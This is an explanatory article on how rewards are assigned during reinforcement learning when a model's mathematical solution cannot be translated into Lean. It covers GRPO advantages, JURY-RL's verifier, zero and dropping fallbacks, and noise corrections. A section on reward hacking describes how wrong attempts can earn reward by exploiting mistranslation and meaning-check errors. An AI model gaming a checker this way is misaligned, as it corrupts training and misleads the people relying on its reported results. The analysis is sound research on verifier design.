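# Assigning reward when a model's solution cannot be translated into a formal proof language

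## How a written solution becomes a reward, and where translation fails

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a checker gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with high rewards more likely. In mathematics, the usual checker compares the final answer with an answer key. This check requires an existing key and does not work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

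Proof assistants such as Lean offer a different check. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician can state a theorem and write a fully formal proof. Its kernel, a small trusted program, accepts the proof only if every step follows. Users can usually build on definitions and theorems from Mathlib, a large shared library.

Language models mostly write mathematics in ordinary sentences and formulas, which must be translated into a formal language before Lean can check them. Automatic translation, called autoformalization, often fails on both correct and wrong solutions. When it fails, a rule called the fallback determines what reward the attempt gets or whether training leaves it out. The simplest fallback is to give a reward of zero. Others drop the attempt from the update, use a judge (a second language model that reads the prose and scores its correctness), blend formal and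 informal scores, or derive a training signal from agreement among the attempts.

### Rewards compared within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common training algorithm for this purpose. For each problem it samples a group of $G$ attempts and measures each attempt against the others. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, write the advantage of attempt $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \varepsilon}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j ,$$

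where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference model, but the limit does not change the sign of the advantage.

When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group earns 1, the formula simplifies to an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for each rewarded attempt and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for each unrewarded one. If two of eight attempts earn the reward, those two get about +1.73 each and the other six get about −0.58 each. If seven of eight earn it, those seven get about +0.38 each and the other gets about −2.65.

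Training therefore lowers the probability of an attempt with zero reward whenever another attempt in the group scored higher, and the effect is strongest when nearly all of them did. If all eight attempts get the same reward, whatever its size, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that problem contribute nothing to the model's update in that step.

### The verifier in JURY-RL, step by step

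JURY-RL trains models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset without using the answer key. Each training step samples eight attempts at each of 128 problems. For each problem, a vote picks the most common final answer, and the verifier receives the question and that answer. In one worked case, the problem is to find the maximum of $xy(72-3x-4y)$ over positive $x$ and $y$ with $3x+4y<72$, and the proposed answer is 1152.

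Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B, a language model trained to write Lean, first produces up to eight candidate translations of the pair. In the worked case, the translation defines the set of all values the expression can take and states that the set's least upper bound is 1152. A usable candidate must compile with the proof left blank, which means Lean can parse it and the types of its parts match.

A Lean statement can compile without meaning the same thing as the question, so a second model, QwQ-32B, compares the two. It is prompted to check the variables, quantifiers, constraints and conclusion, and to ignore whether the answer is right. One candidate that passes this consistency check moves to the next step.

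A third model, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, then writes up to sixteen proofs of the chosen statement, stopping at the first one that Lean accepts. In the worked case, the proof shows that $x=8$, $y=6$ reaches 1152, then uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to show that no larger value is possible. Chen and colleagues store every result, so checking a repeated question and answer takes almost no time. Verifying new pairs adds about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise takes about 100.

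If Lean accepts a proof, the answer counts as verified, and the attempts that gave it earn 1 while the rest earn 0. Otherwise, a fallback based on the minority answers sets the rewards. Lean never checks the model's own reasoning, because the prover writes a new proof. An attempt that reached 1152 through faulty reasoning therefore earns the same reward as one that derived it correctly.

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in much the same way. It generates several translations, discards those that fail to compile, and gives a prover the one that scores best for preserving meaning.

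### Where a run ends without a verdict

A run can end without verifying the solution in four ways: no candidate translation compiles, the meaning check rejects every candidate that compiles, the prover uses up its tries, or the pipeline itself malfunctions. The first two are formalization failures. All four leave the attempt inconclusive, because the outcome alone does not show whether the mathematics, the translation or the proof search is at fault.

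A large share of answers can be lost at the compile stage. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled 32 solutions to each of 378 short-answer problems and grouped them by final answer. They then used a general 7-billion-parameter coding model to translate up to four of the most common answers per problem into Lean. Of the 1,403 answers, 52.8% yielded no usable Lean statement and another 17.9% yielded one with type errors, so about seven in ten failed before proof search began. A further 19.3% yielded a statement that compiled but was not proved, and 10.0% yielded one that was proved. Most of the 1,403 answers were wrong, since at most one per problem can be right, but this does not explain the translation failures, because a wrong answer is no harder to state in Lean than a right one.

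The meaning check makes errors of its own. On MATH500, a 500-problem test set from MATH, the checker in JURY-RL passes 94.9% of the faithful translations and so throws away about one in twenty; on CriticLeanBench, a collection of translations from outside the training data, it throws away about one in eight. How to read a rejection depends on how good the translator is. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, give the share of rejections that are real translation errors as

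$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f},$$

where $e$ is the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, $m$ the share of unfaithful ones that the check lets through, and $f$ the share of faithful ones that it rejects. Take $f=m=10\%$. With a translator that is wrong 30% of the time, 79% of rejections are real errors. With one that is wrong 1% of the time, only 8% are, and nearly every rejection is the checker's mistake. Better translation makes the rejections rarer and less informative.

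Proof search can also fail on true statements. When Chen and colleagues allowed the verifier one try, it verified only around 30% of correct answers during training; with sixteen tries, it verified nearly 90%. On MATH500, going from sixteen tries to sixty-four raised the share of correct answers verified only from 87.6% to 91.1%, and took about twice as long. Results are much worse on harder problems. The full Mathesis system proved 18% of its 488 proof problems from China's college entrance exam within 32 tries. The claims in such problems are true, so the other 82% were failures of the pipeline.

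A translation error can also surface only at this stage. In one Mathesis example, the terms of a sequence are numbered 1 to $n$, but the Lean version sums the terms numbered 0 to $n-1$. The Lean statement compiles but is unprovable, and a log would show sixteen failed proofs with no sign of the indexing error.

Some translations fail because a server crashes, memory runs out or software versions don't match. Bourigault and colleagues list missing imports and library mismatches among the reasons a statement fails to compile. Mathlib's theorem names change over time, so a translation that uses a newer name will fail on an older copy of the library. These failures are not evidence about the model's solution, and the same translation may well succeed once the technical problem is fixed.

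### Checked and failed

Once the pipeline has an accepted formal version, an attempt can also be checked and fail. Lean may reject the attempt's own proof after translation, or the prover may prove the opposite of the claim. Either result is much stronger evidence against the attempt than a search that finds no proof. *VeriLogic* (2026), a training method for logic questions whose answers are true, false or unknown, makes this distinction in its rewards. It does not count the answer "unknown" as verified just because the prover could prove neither the claim nor its opposite.

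JURY-RL has no step that tries to disprove an answer. Its verifier returns 1 or 0, and 0 covers both wrong answers and correct ones the pipeline could not confirm. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the answer was correct when the verifier was inconclusive. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the verifier was inconclusive on 47.0% of groups at the start of training and 29.3% at checkpoint 400. The most common answer was correct in 50.9% of all groups at the start and 67.9% at checkpoint 400. The verifier confirms 88.0% of correct answers on the training set. If that rate held throughout, the most common answer was correct in about 13% of the inconclusive groups at the start and 28% at checkpoint 400.

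In this setting, most inconclusive answers were wrong, but the proportion fell as the model improved. MATH is also easy to translate. On material where translation fails more often, more of the inconclusive answers would probably be correct from the beginning.

### How often translation succeeds

A pipeline's coverage is the share of problems or attempts for which it produces an accepted formal version. Most published rates measure something weaker. Chen and colleagues, for example, report how often their translator produced a Lean statement that compiles. It did so for 477 of the 500 problems in MATH500 (95.4%) and for 97.1% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems. The rate was only 71.5% on ProofNet, which contains undergraduate textbook theorems, 74.2% on a set from the Putnam university competition, and 66.7% on AIME 2025, an American contest for strong school students.

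None of these figures measures how many translations were faithful. An unfaithful translation can still compile. In the first run that *Beyond Correctness* (2026) documents, all five formalizations were empty files, which compile without error. After a new rule required some content, a later output defined "congruent number" as simply "True". The error in the other Mathesis example is subtler. The problem was to show that a sequence is arithmetic, but the translator included that conclusion among the assumptions, which lets a prover prove the theorem at once.

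A translation can look careful and still be wrong because of a convention in the library. Zhang and colleagues describe a statement that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity, which makes the Lean statement false.

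When the faulty statement is easier than the original, a wrong attempt receives the reward, which is a false positive. Only 50.9% of the most common answers were correct at the start of training, but JURY-RL's verifier accepted 53.0% of them, so it must have accepted some wrong ones. Bourigault and colleagues audited a sample of 45 cases by hand and estimated that about 43% of the statements their pipeline proved were faithful to the problem. For a problem whose answer was 129, one proved statement was only that some number exceeds 125 and equals 129. A single annotator did the audit, and it covered the weakest of their three translators, so the 43% is not a reliable estimate for stronger pipelines.

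Newer work reports both how often translations compile and how often they are faithful. *MathForm* (2026) introduces an 8-billion-parameter translator whose pass rates, averaged over six benchmarks, are 88.06% for syntax and 72.37% for consistency of meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested translators on 227 statements from university textbooks and accepted a translation if it compiled and language-model judges gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two most recent translators, while a second model had to agree for the others.

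| Translator | Material | Compiles | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathForm, 8B (*MathForm*) | six benchmarks | 88.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.2, single try (Zhang and colleagues) | 227 textbook statements | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, drafting and Lean feedback | same | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, single try | same | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single try | same | 96.0% | 83.3% |

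In the GPT-5.2 rows, letting the model see Lean's error messages and try again raised the compile rate by 49.3 percentage points on average, but 22.1 of those points were statements that failed the test of meaning. Repeated repair tends to produce a statement that compiles but may not express the original theorem. For the two newest models, the gap between compiling and passing that test has another cause. A follow-up review classed only 4 of their 54 rejected translations as real errors and attributed most of the rest to the judge, which suggests that 83.3% understates their accuracy. This evidence is limited because Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of the review, partly on its own output, and both models may have seen the public textbooks in training.

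These last figures come from single textbook statements, which are short and self-contained, but they suggest that the translators in the published training experiments, such as the 32-billion-parameter model in JURY-RL, are no longer the best available. The choice of translator matters a great deal, and size is a poor guide to which works best. Bourigault and colleagues changed only the translator and got at least one proved answer on 28% of problems with their general coding model, 79% with an 8-billion-parameter model specialized for Lean proofs, and 64% with the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model. Statements from the two specialized models compiled about equally often, but the prover proved fewer of those from the larger one.

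### Failures that hit the problem and failures that hit the attempt

JURY-RL calls its verifier once per problem, so a failed translation affects all eight attempts equally. Even if a pipeline checked each distinct answer separately, most failures would still affect the whole group, because the hard part to translate is usually the question. In Bourigault and colleagues' data, the average share of sampled solutions whose answer reached a well-formed Lean statement was 0.66 in algebra, 0.49 in geometry and 0.28 in calculus and analysis, and it fell from 0.80 on the easiest problems to 0.52 on the hardest. The model in training can do very little about these failures because it does not write the questions.

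Several recent pipelines formalize the model's reasoning on logic problems by asking for steps in a fixed format alongside its prose. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), each step lists the earlier steps it depends on, its conclusion, and the rule of logic that connects them. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) has the model break its argument into small problems for a formal checker. A correct answer earns 1.0 if every step passes and 0.3 if some step does not. These designs can catch a right answer with a bad argument, which a check of only the question and answer cannot.

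Checking a written mathematical proof also requires far more translation, because the pipeline has to get both the statement and the argument right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) therefore uses two judges, one that sees the theorem without the proof and one that sees the proof without the theorem. Small errors add up over a proof. The baseline in *LeanTutor* (2026), a system for tutoring students in proofs, translated 32.9% of individual proof commands correctly but only 6.7% of whole correct proofs. At rates like these, a failed check is weaker evidence that the original proof is wrong, because Lean may be rejecting a step that was mistranslated. A correct attempt that loses its reward this way is a false negative.

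When a pipeline translates the reasoning, it can succeed on a correct solution that spells out each step but fail on another correct solution to the same problem that skips a routine calculation or uses its own notation. GRPO then compares the two within one group, so any difference in their rewards influences how the model learns to write. The model can change its writing, though not the question, and it will if the fallback reward for untranslated solutions favors doing so.

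### Two invented examples

Two examples with invented numbers illustrate the arithmetic of the fallbacks. In both, the pipeline formalizes each attempt separately and can return "checked and failed". "Untranslatable" means that formalization failed.

The eight attempts at one problem form a single GRPO group. Three are correct and verified, three are correct but untranslatable, and two are wrong and failed the pipeline's check. An answer key would reward the six correct attempts, but the formal check alone confirms only three.

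The model can write in either of two styles. Explicit writing states every step and is correct 60% of the time. Compressed writing skips steps and is correct 50% of the time. The table gives the outcomes within each kind of attempt.

| Outcome | Explicit, correct | Explicit, wrong | Compressed, correct | Compressed, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 80% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Untranslatable | 15% | 20% | 75% | 80% |
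| Checked and failed | 5% | 78% | 5% | 18% |

The 2% of wrong attempts that pass represent unfaithful translations that made the claim easier, and the 5% of correct attempts that fail represent proofs garbled in translation. Of the explicit attempts, 17% are untranslatable ($0.6 \times 15\% + 0.4 \times 20\%$), compared with 77.5% of the compressed ones. Among the untranslatable attempts, 53% of the explicit and 48% of the compressed are correct, so in this example an attempt that can't be translated is about as likely to be correct as wrong.

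## Scoring the failed attempt zero

Using zero as the fallback gives an inconclusive attempt the same reward as a wrong one. The effect under GRPO depends on whether translation failed for every attempt in the group or only some of them.

If the pipeline cannot formalize the question, all eight attempts earn 0, so every advantage is 0 and the problem adds nothing to the update. No correct attempt becomes less likely, but the compute spent on sampling and checking is wasted. In the JURY-RL run with Qwen2.5-7B, the verifier was inconclusive on 47.0% of groups at the start, so a zero fallback would have left about 60 of the 128 problems in each step without a training signal. When Chen and colleagues tried scoring these attempts zero, their models scored 1.3 points lower on average than with the fallback they adopted.

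If only some attempts fail, the zeros have an effect. In the invented group of eight, three attempts earn 1 and five earn 0, so $p = 3/8$. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from an answer key.

| Attempts | With an answer key | With a zero fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct and verified | +0.58 | +1.29 |
| 3 correct but untranslatable | +0.58 | −0.77 |
| 2 wrong | −1.73 | −0.77 |

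Training now pushes half of the correct attempts down as hard as the wrong ones, and pushes the wrong ones down less than half as hard as it would if an answer key scored the attempts. With better translation, fewer correct attempts would be penalized, but each would be penalized more. If the pipeline verified five of the six correct attempts, the sixth would get an advantage of −1.29.

### What the rule selects for

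The two invented writing styles show the effect of unequal failure rates. With an answer key, explicit writing would earn 0.60 on average and compressed writing 0.50. With a zero fallback, explicit writing earns $0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.488$ and compressed writing earns $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.11$. Explicit writing still averages more, as it should, but the gap is almost four times as wide.

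Compressed writing could not close this gap by becoming more accurate. Even if it were always correct, its reward would be 0.20, the same as for explicit writing that is correct only 23% of the time.

In a large group with equal numbers of compressed and explicit attempts, the mean reward is 0.299 and the standard deviation is 0.458. A correct compressed attempt then has an average advantage of $(0.20 - 0.299)/0.458 = -0.22$, so training makes correct compressed solutions rarer. As explicit attempts become more common, the group mean rises towards 0.488 and the average advantage of a correct compressed attempt falls towards −0.58.

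The same pressure can affect the choice of method. The maximization problem from JURY-RL has a short solution using the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. A student could also set the partial derivatives to zero, which gives $x=8$, $y=6$, and then argue that the function must reach its maximum inside the region. A pipeline that translates the student's own argument would probably fail more often on the second solution, which needs derivatives and a proof that a maximum exists. A zero fallback would favor the inequality method even if the model used both equally well. JURY-RL does not create this pressure because it never checks the model's own argument.

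When a whole subject is hard to formalize, most of its groups earn all zeros, so the model gets less practice in it but no penalty. A model trained with a pipeline like Bourigault and colleagues', which handled algebra far better than calculus, would learn more from algebra than algebra's share of the training problems suggests.

Selecting for translatable writing is welcome when every good solution can easily take the required form, as with the logic puzzles in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*. The model must justify each step with one rule from a short list, and the training penalizes unreadable output even more than bad logic. This is reasonable because the listed rules are enough to solve the puzzles and the models learn the format in a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. Of 6,129 responses from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 5,844 contained a readable list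 of steps. Explicit steps also help human readers, and a skipped step sometimes hides a real gap.

No short list of rules covers every good argument in mathematics as a whole. A solution may fail to translate because it relies on a theorem that Mathlib lacks, and writing the solution out more carefully won't help. In that case, a zero teaches the model to avoid the theorem.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the checker instead of doing the task. Scoring a failed attempt zero prevents one common form of it, in which confident wording persuades an informal grader, because no such grader reads the prose after the formal check fails. A wrong attempt can then earn reward only through errors in the translator and its meaning check. The translator would have to turn the attempt into a different claim that Lean can prove, and the meaning check would have to accept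 that claim.

Both make enough mistakes to exploit. On JURY-RL's training set, 84.5% of the answers that the verifier accepted were correct. Chen and colleagues trace its errors to steps such as translation, not to Lean. At the start of training, the verifier accepted 53.0% of the most common answers. If 15.5% of those accepted answers were wrong, it accepted about 17% of all the wrong answers it checked. This estimate is rough because the 84.5% figure may not apply to the start of training.

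Wrong acceptances do the most damage on hard problems. If the pipeline accepts only one attempt in a group of eight and that attempt is wrong, it gets an advantage of +2.65, while the other seven get −0.38 each, including any that were correct but untranslatable. Training then makes the accepted attempt's wording more common, including whatever caused the mistranslation. If a style always produced wrong solutions but the translator turned half of them into something provable, its average reward would be 0.50, higher than the 0.488 for explicit writing.

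This risk is smaller in JURY-RL than in a pipeline that formalizes a whole written proof. JURY-RL's translator never receives the model's prose, while a whole-proof translator receives every sentence, including vague ones that can be interpreted as easier claims.

### Treating a denied reward as noise

A designer can keep the zero and try to correct for it statistically by treating each wrongly denied reward as a label that noise has flipped. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for checkers that compare a final answer with a key. These checkers also reject some correct answers. In one of the paper's examples, the checker rejects 0.028672 when the key is the equal fraction 448/15625. The paper cites an analysis in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker marked wrong were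 correct.

Let $R^*$ be 1 if an attempt is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tilde R$ be the reward the checker gives. The model has two error rates:

$$\rho_0 = P(\tilde R = 1 \mid R^* = 0), \qquad \rho_1 = P(\tilde R = 0 \mid R^* = 1).$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the false-positive rate and $\rho_1$ the false-negative rate, and their sum must be below 1. A correct attempt earns $1-\rho_1$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho_0$, which a single line can express:

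$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R^*] = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)R^* + \rho_0 .$$

The backward correction solves this equation for $R^*$ and uses the result as the reward:

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, an accepted attempt gets 1.286 and a rejected one −0.143. A correct attempt then averages $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$, and a wrong one averages 0, as they should. The correction requires knowing both rates, and it amplifies random variation when the denominator is small.

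The forward correction needs only $\rho_1$. It multiplies each attempt's contribution to the update by a weight $w$, which is $\rho_1$ for an accepted attempt and $\rho_1 - 1$ for a rejected one. The average weight of a correct attempt is

$$(1-\rho_1)\rho_1 + \rho_1(\rho_1-1) = 0,$$

and that of a wrong attempt is

$$\rho_0\rho_1 + (1-\rho_0)(\rho_1-1) = -(1-\rho_0-\rho_1).$$

On average, then, the update leaves correct attempts alone and makes wrong ones less likely. Probabilities sum to 1, so this also makes correct attempts more likely. To put it formally, let $G$ be the score, the change in the weights that makes an attempt more likely. It averages zero over the model's own attempts, and the ideal update is $\mathbb{E}[R^*G]$. The forward correction therefore gives

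$$\mathbb{E}[wG] = -(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,\mathbb{E}[(1-R^*)G] = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,\mathbb{E}[R^*G],$$

which points in the same direction as the ideal update.

In the group of eight, the checker missed three of six correct attempts and accepted no wrong ones, so $\rho_1 = 0.5$ and $\rho_0 = 0$. The backward correction gives each verified attempt 2 and every other attempt 0, so the total is 6, the true number of correct attempts. The forward correction gives each verified attempt +0.5 and every other attempt −0.5. The values of the six correct attempts sum to zero, but each untranslatable one is still penalized as much as a wrong one, because neither correction distinguishes the correct attempts from the wrong ones among those the checker rejected.

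GRPO's usual normalization cancels any correction that only rescales the rewards and adds a constant. For example, corrected rewards of 2 and 0 give advantages of +1.29 and −0.77, the same as before the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore skip normalization and use the corrected values in the update in place of the advantages.

### Estimating the false-negative rate

To estimate $\rho_1$ during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected attempts to TinyV, a small judge model with 1.5 billion parameters. Suppose the checker accepts 400 attempts and rejects 600, and the judge checks 60 of the rejected ones and marks 10 as correct. Scaling up from that sample gives an estimate of about 100 false negatives among the 600. If the 400 accepted attempts are all correct, the estimate of $\rho_1$ is $100/(400+100) = 0.2$. A moving average then smooths the estimate across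 training steps.

The judge's verdicts affect only this rate, so its approval of an attempt does not earn that attempt any reward. Its mistakes can still distort the estimate, which comes out too high if the judge wrongly approves some of the rejected attempts. Counting every accepted attempt as correct would also be wrong with a Lean pipeline like JURY-RL's.

The main experiment trained four models with a rule-based checker. The table gives average percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Appeals rewarded" means that rejected attempts that TinyV approved received the reward, with no further correction.

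| Model | Before training | Checker alone | Appeals rewarded | Appeals with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the checker alone. Rewarding the appeals directly did worse than ignoring them on three of the four models. In a separate test with artificial noise ($\rho_0 = 0.1$, $\rho_1 = 0.2$), both corrections did nearly as well as training on clean rewards when each model had eight tries per problem.

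These gains may not come from correcting the noise. The forward weight equals $\tilde R - (1-\rho_1)$, the uncorrected reward minus a constant. Because the score averages zero, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the expected update of a plain policy gradient, the simpler method on which GRPO builds. Under the noise model's assumptions, uncorrected rewards already give an expected update of $(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,\mathbb{E}[R^*G]$, so constant noise weakens the signal without changing its direction.

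The corrected runs also differ from ordinary GRPO in that they don't divide by each group's standard deviation. This changes the weight of each problem and the size of the updates, which could explain some or all of the improvement. A sweep of deliberately wrong estimates is consistent with this explanation. With a true $\rho_1$ of 0.2, the forward correction scored about the same across estimates near that value, as expected if the estimate mainly sets a constant. A run with uncorrected rewards minus a fixed constant, also without normalization, would separate the two effects, but the main comparisons do not include one.

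### When failure depends on writing style

The noise model assumes that the checker's error rates are the same for every attempt and that, among attempts that are equally correct or incorrect, its errors don't depend on how the model wrote them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers can violate both assumptions. Formalization failure violates them directly, because notation and skipped steps affect whether a translation succeeds.

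Let $\rho_1(y)$ be the false-negative rate for an attempt $y$, let $\bar\rho_1$ be the average rate, and keep $\rho_0$ constant. The expected uncorrected update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R G] = (1-\rho_0-\bar\rho_1)\,\mathbb{E}[R^*G] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\rho_1(y)-\bar\rho_1)R^*G\big].$$

The last term makes correct attempts less likely if they are harder to translate than average, and more likely if they are easier. Correcting with the average rate does not remove this term.

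In the style example, $\rho_1$ is 20% for explicit writing and 80% for compressed writing. With equal numbers of both styles, the pooled rate is 47%. The table shows the average reward of each style under different corrections.

| Average reward | Explicit | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Zero fallback, no correction | 0.488 | 0.11 |
| Backward correction, one pooled rate | 0.92 | 0.18 |
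| Backward correction, one rate per style | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The pooled correction restores the overall average of 0.55 but gives nearly all of the added reward to the style that already had too much. Separate rates for each style fix this, but a verified compressed attempt then counts 5.4, compared with 1.3 for a verified explicit one, and a wrong compressed attempt that is verified by mistake also counts 5.4. The pipeline must also sort attempts by style and estimate a rate for each while the model's writing keeps changing.

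When the question itself cannot be formalized, the false-negative rate for that problem is 100%. This makes the denominator of the backward correction zero or negative, and no choice of rates can recover the missing information.

Cai and colleagues tested noise that varies with answer format. They set the false-positive rate at 20% throughout and the false-negative rate at 5% for ordinary formats and 45% for risky ones, such as a decimal answer or one outside the required box. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without correction lowered its average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Accuracy reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

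These results show that the corrected updates can still work when the error rates vary. They are weaker evidence about whether training makes a model give up good mathematics. A model can box its answer without changing how it solves the problem, and the benchmarks also use a rule-based checker, so a shift towards the safe format would probably raise the score. In autoformalization, the harm occurs when the safe form excludes good solutions, and this test does not include that case.

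### Comparing each step with others of its kind

Another remedy, used in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, is to score every step of a logic argument and compare that score with the recent average for steps that use the same rule of inference. If steps that use a rule often fail verification, a new step that uses it is compared with a lower average.

A malformed step scores 0, and a well-formed step scores 0.1 if its conclusion does not follow. If the conclusion follows but the step misapplies its named rule or adds nothing new to the proof, it scores 0.3. A step that passes every check scores 1. The step's verification advantage is

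$$A^v = R^v - b_\rho ,$$

where $R^v$ is the step's score and $b_\rho$ is the running average for its rule $\rho$. The average starts at 0.5, and each update keeps 90% of the old value and takes 10% from the current batch. Training limits $b_\rho$ to between 0.30 and 0.70. It then adds three times this advantage to a separate one for reaching the right answer, which only the steps that support the answer receive.

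Suppose steps under an easy rule score 1 in 80% of cases, steps under a hard rule score 1 in 30%, and all other steps score 0.1. The two rules then average 0.82 and 0.37. If the model uses both equally often, subtracting the overall average of 0.595 from every score leaves steps under the easy rule with +0.225 on average and steps under the hard rule with −0.225, so the model would learn to avoid the hard rule. Subtracting a separate value for each rule brings the hard rule's average to 0. The easy rule still averages +0.12 because the upper limit holds its value at 0.70.

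The running averages track real differences between rules. On held-out data, the per-rule averages predicted a step's score with an error of 0.18 at training step 100, versus 0.24 for a single global average. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full method beat the best competing method by 3.23 points in answer accuracy and 10.75 points in the share of steps that pass the rule check. No experiment isolates the effect of the centering. The closest ablation removed the whole verification component and lowered accuracy on hard problems from 44.89% to 37.86%.

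Checking was also much easier for this method than for a Lean pipeline, because its premises are already in formal logic and the model writes its conclusions as formulas. In an audit of 31,588 step checks, only 654 failed because the software could not process the input, and no solver ran out of time. Almost every failed check therefore reflected a fault in the step. The per-rule averages adjust for how hard each rule is to use correctly, whereas a zero fallback needs an adjustment for translation failures.

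The idea could still carry over to writing styles. In the style example, subtracting each style's own average, 0.488 or 0.11, removes the pressure to switch styles. A correct compressed attempt then gets $0.20 - 0.11 = +0.09$ on average and a wrong one gets −0.09, so training again favors correct compressed work, without needing a judge to estimate error rates. However, centering also removes the advantage that explicit writing deserves for being correct more often. It also doesn't help correct attempts that fail to translate, since they still score below their style's average.

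The published limits would undo much of the benefit. With a floor of 0.30, compressed writing would average $0.11 - 0.30 = -0.19$, and even its correct attempts would average −0.10. A lower floor would solve this but would also protect styles that fail because their mathematics is bad. A translation pipeline also has no way to test whether a classifier has put an attempt in the right style, whereas the logic checker can confirm that a step uses the rule it names.

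## Leaving the failed attempt out, or translating it again

A reward of 0 can penalize correct work, and the simplest way to avoid this is to keep attempts without a verdict out of the update. Dropping deletes the attempt before GRPO computes the group's mean, so training compares only attempts with a verdict. Masking leaves the attempt in the mean with a reward of 0, then sets its advantage to 0. A stricter rule discards the whole problem when any of its attempts lacks a verdict. The table applies all three methods to the group of eight.

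| Attempts | Dropped before the mean | Masked after the mean | Whole problem discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct and verified | +0.82 | +1.29 | 0 |
| 3 correct but untranslatable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 wrong, checked and failed | −1.22 | −0.77 | 0 |

Dropping the untranslatable attempts leaves five, three of which earn 1, so $p = 3/5$. The dropped attempts are no longer penalized for being hard to translate, but any that are correct earn no reward.

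Dropping inconclusive attempts only works if the pipeline can also return "checked and failed", which JURY-RL's cannot. If a similar pipeline checked each attempt separately and dropped the inconclusive ones, only verified attempts would remain. These would all have an advantage of 0, so training would stop.

### Effects on the batch and the cost

Leaving out attempts whose translation failed shrinks the groups. In the style example, only 1.8 of eight compressed attempts get a verdict on average, which often leaves nothing to compare.

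Leaving out failed attempts can also shrink the update, because many implementations divide the summed update by the number of tokens in the batch. If three of eight equally long attempts are left out but their tokens still count in that total, the other five carry five-eighths of the weight they would have if the total were recomputed. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to write program specifications in Lean, divides by the number of unmasked tokens only. It also masks just part of an attempt where that is enough. When an answer starts repeating itself and hits the length limit, it gets a reward of 0, but the text more than 200 tokens past the start of the repetition has no effect on the update.

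An advantage of 0 does not always remove an attempt completely. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the penalty for drifting from a reference model still applies unless the mask covers it too.

Discarding whole problems takes more sampling. If 17% of explicit attempts are untranslatable and the failures are independent, all eight attempts get a verdict in only $0.83^8 = 22.5\%$ of groups, so filling a batch would take about 4.4 times as much sampling. A milder version discards a problem only when the question itself cannot be formalized. In Chen and colleagues' JURY-RL run, 47.0% of groups were inconclusive at the start, and replacing every such group at that rate would take about 1.9 times the sampling.

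*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO, already includes a mechanism for this. It discards problems on which all attempts are right or all are wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) reports a test of this method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which 29 of 40 training steps needed a second round of sampling. The run therefore did 1.725 times as much sampling as one that never refilled its batches.

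The same test shows that partial credit can interfere with filtering. The run that never refilled filtered groups by total reward, which included terms besides correctness. Those terms differed between attempts even when every attempt was wrong, so nearly all such groups stayed in. Its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0%, while accuracy in the run that filtered on correctness rose from 71.4% to 76.3%. A Lean pipeline that gives a small bonus for a translation that compiles should likewise filter groups by the verdicts alone.

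### Clear when confident, obscure when unsure

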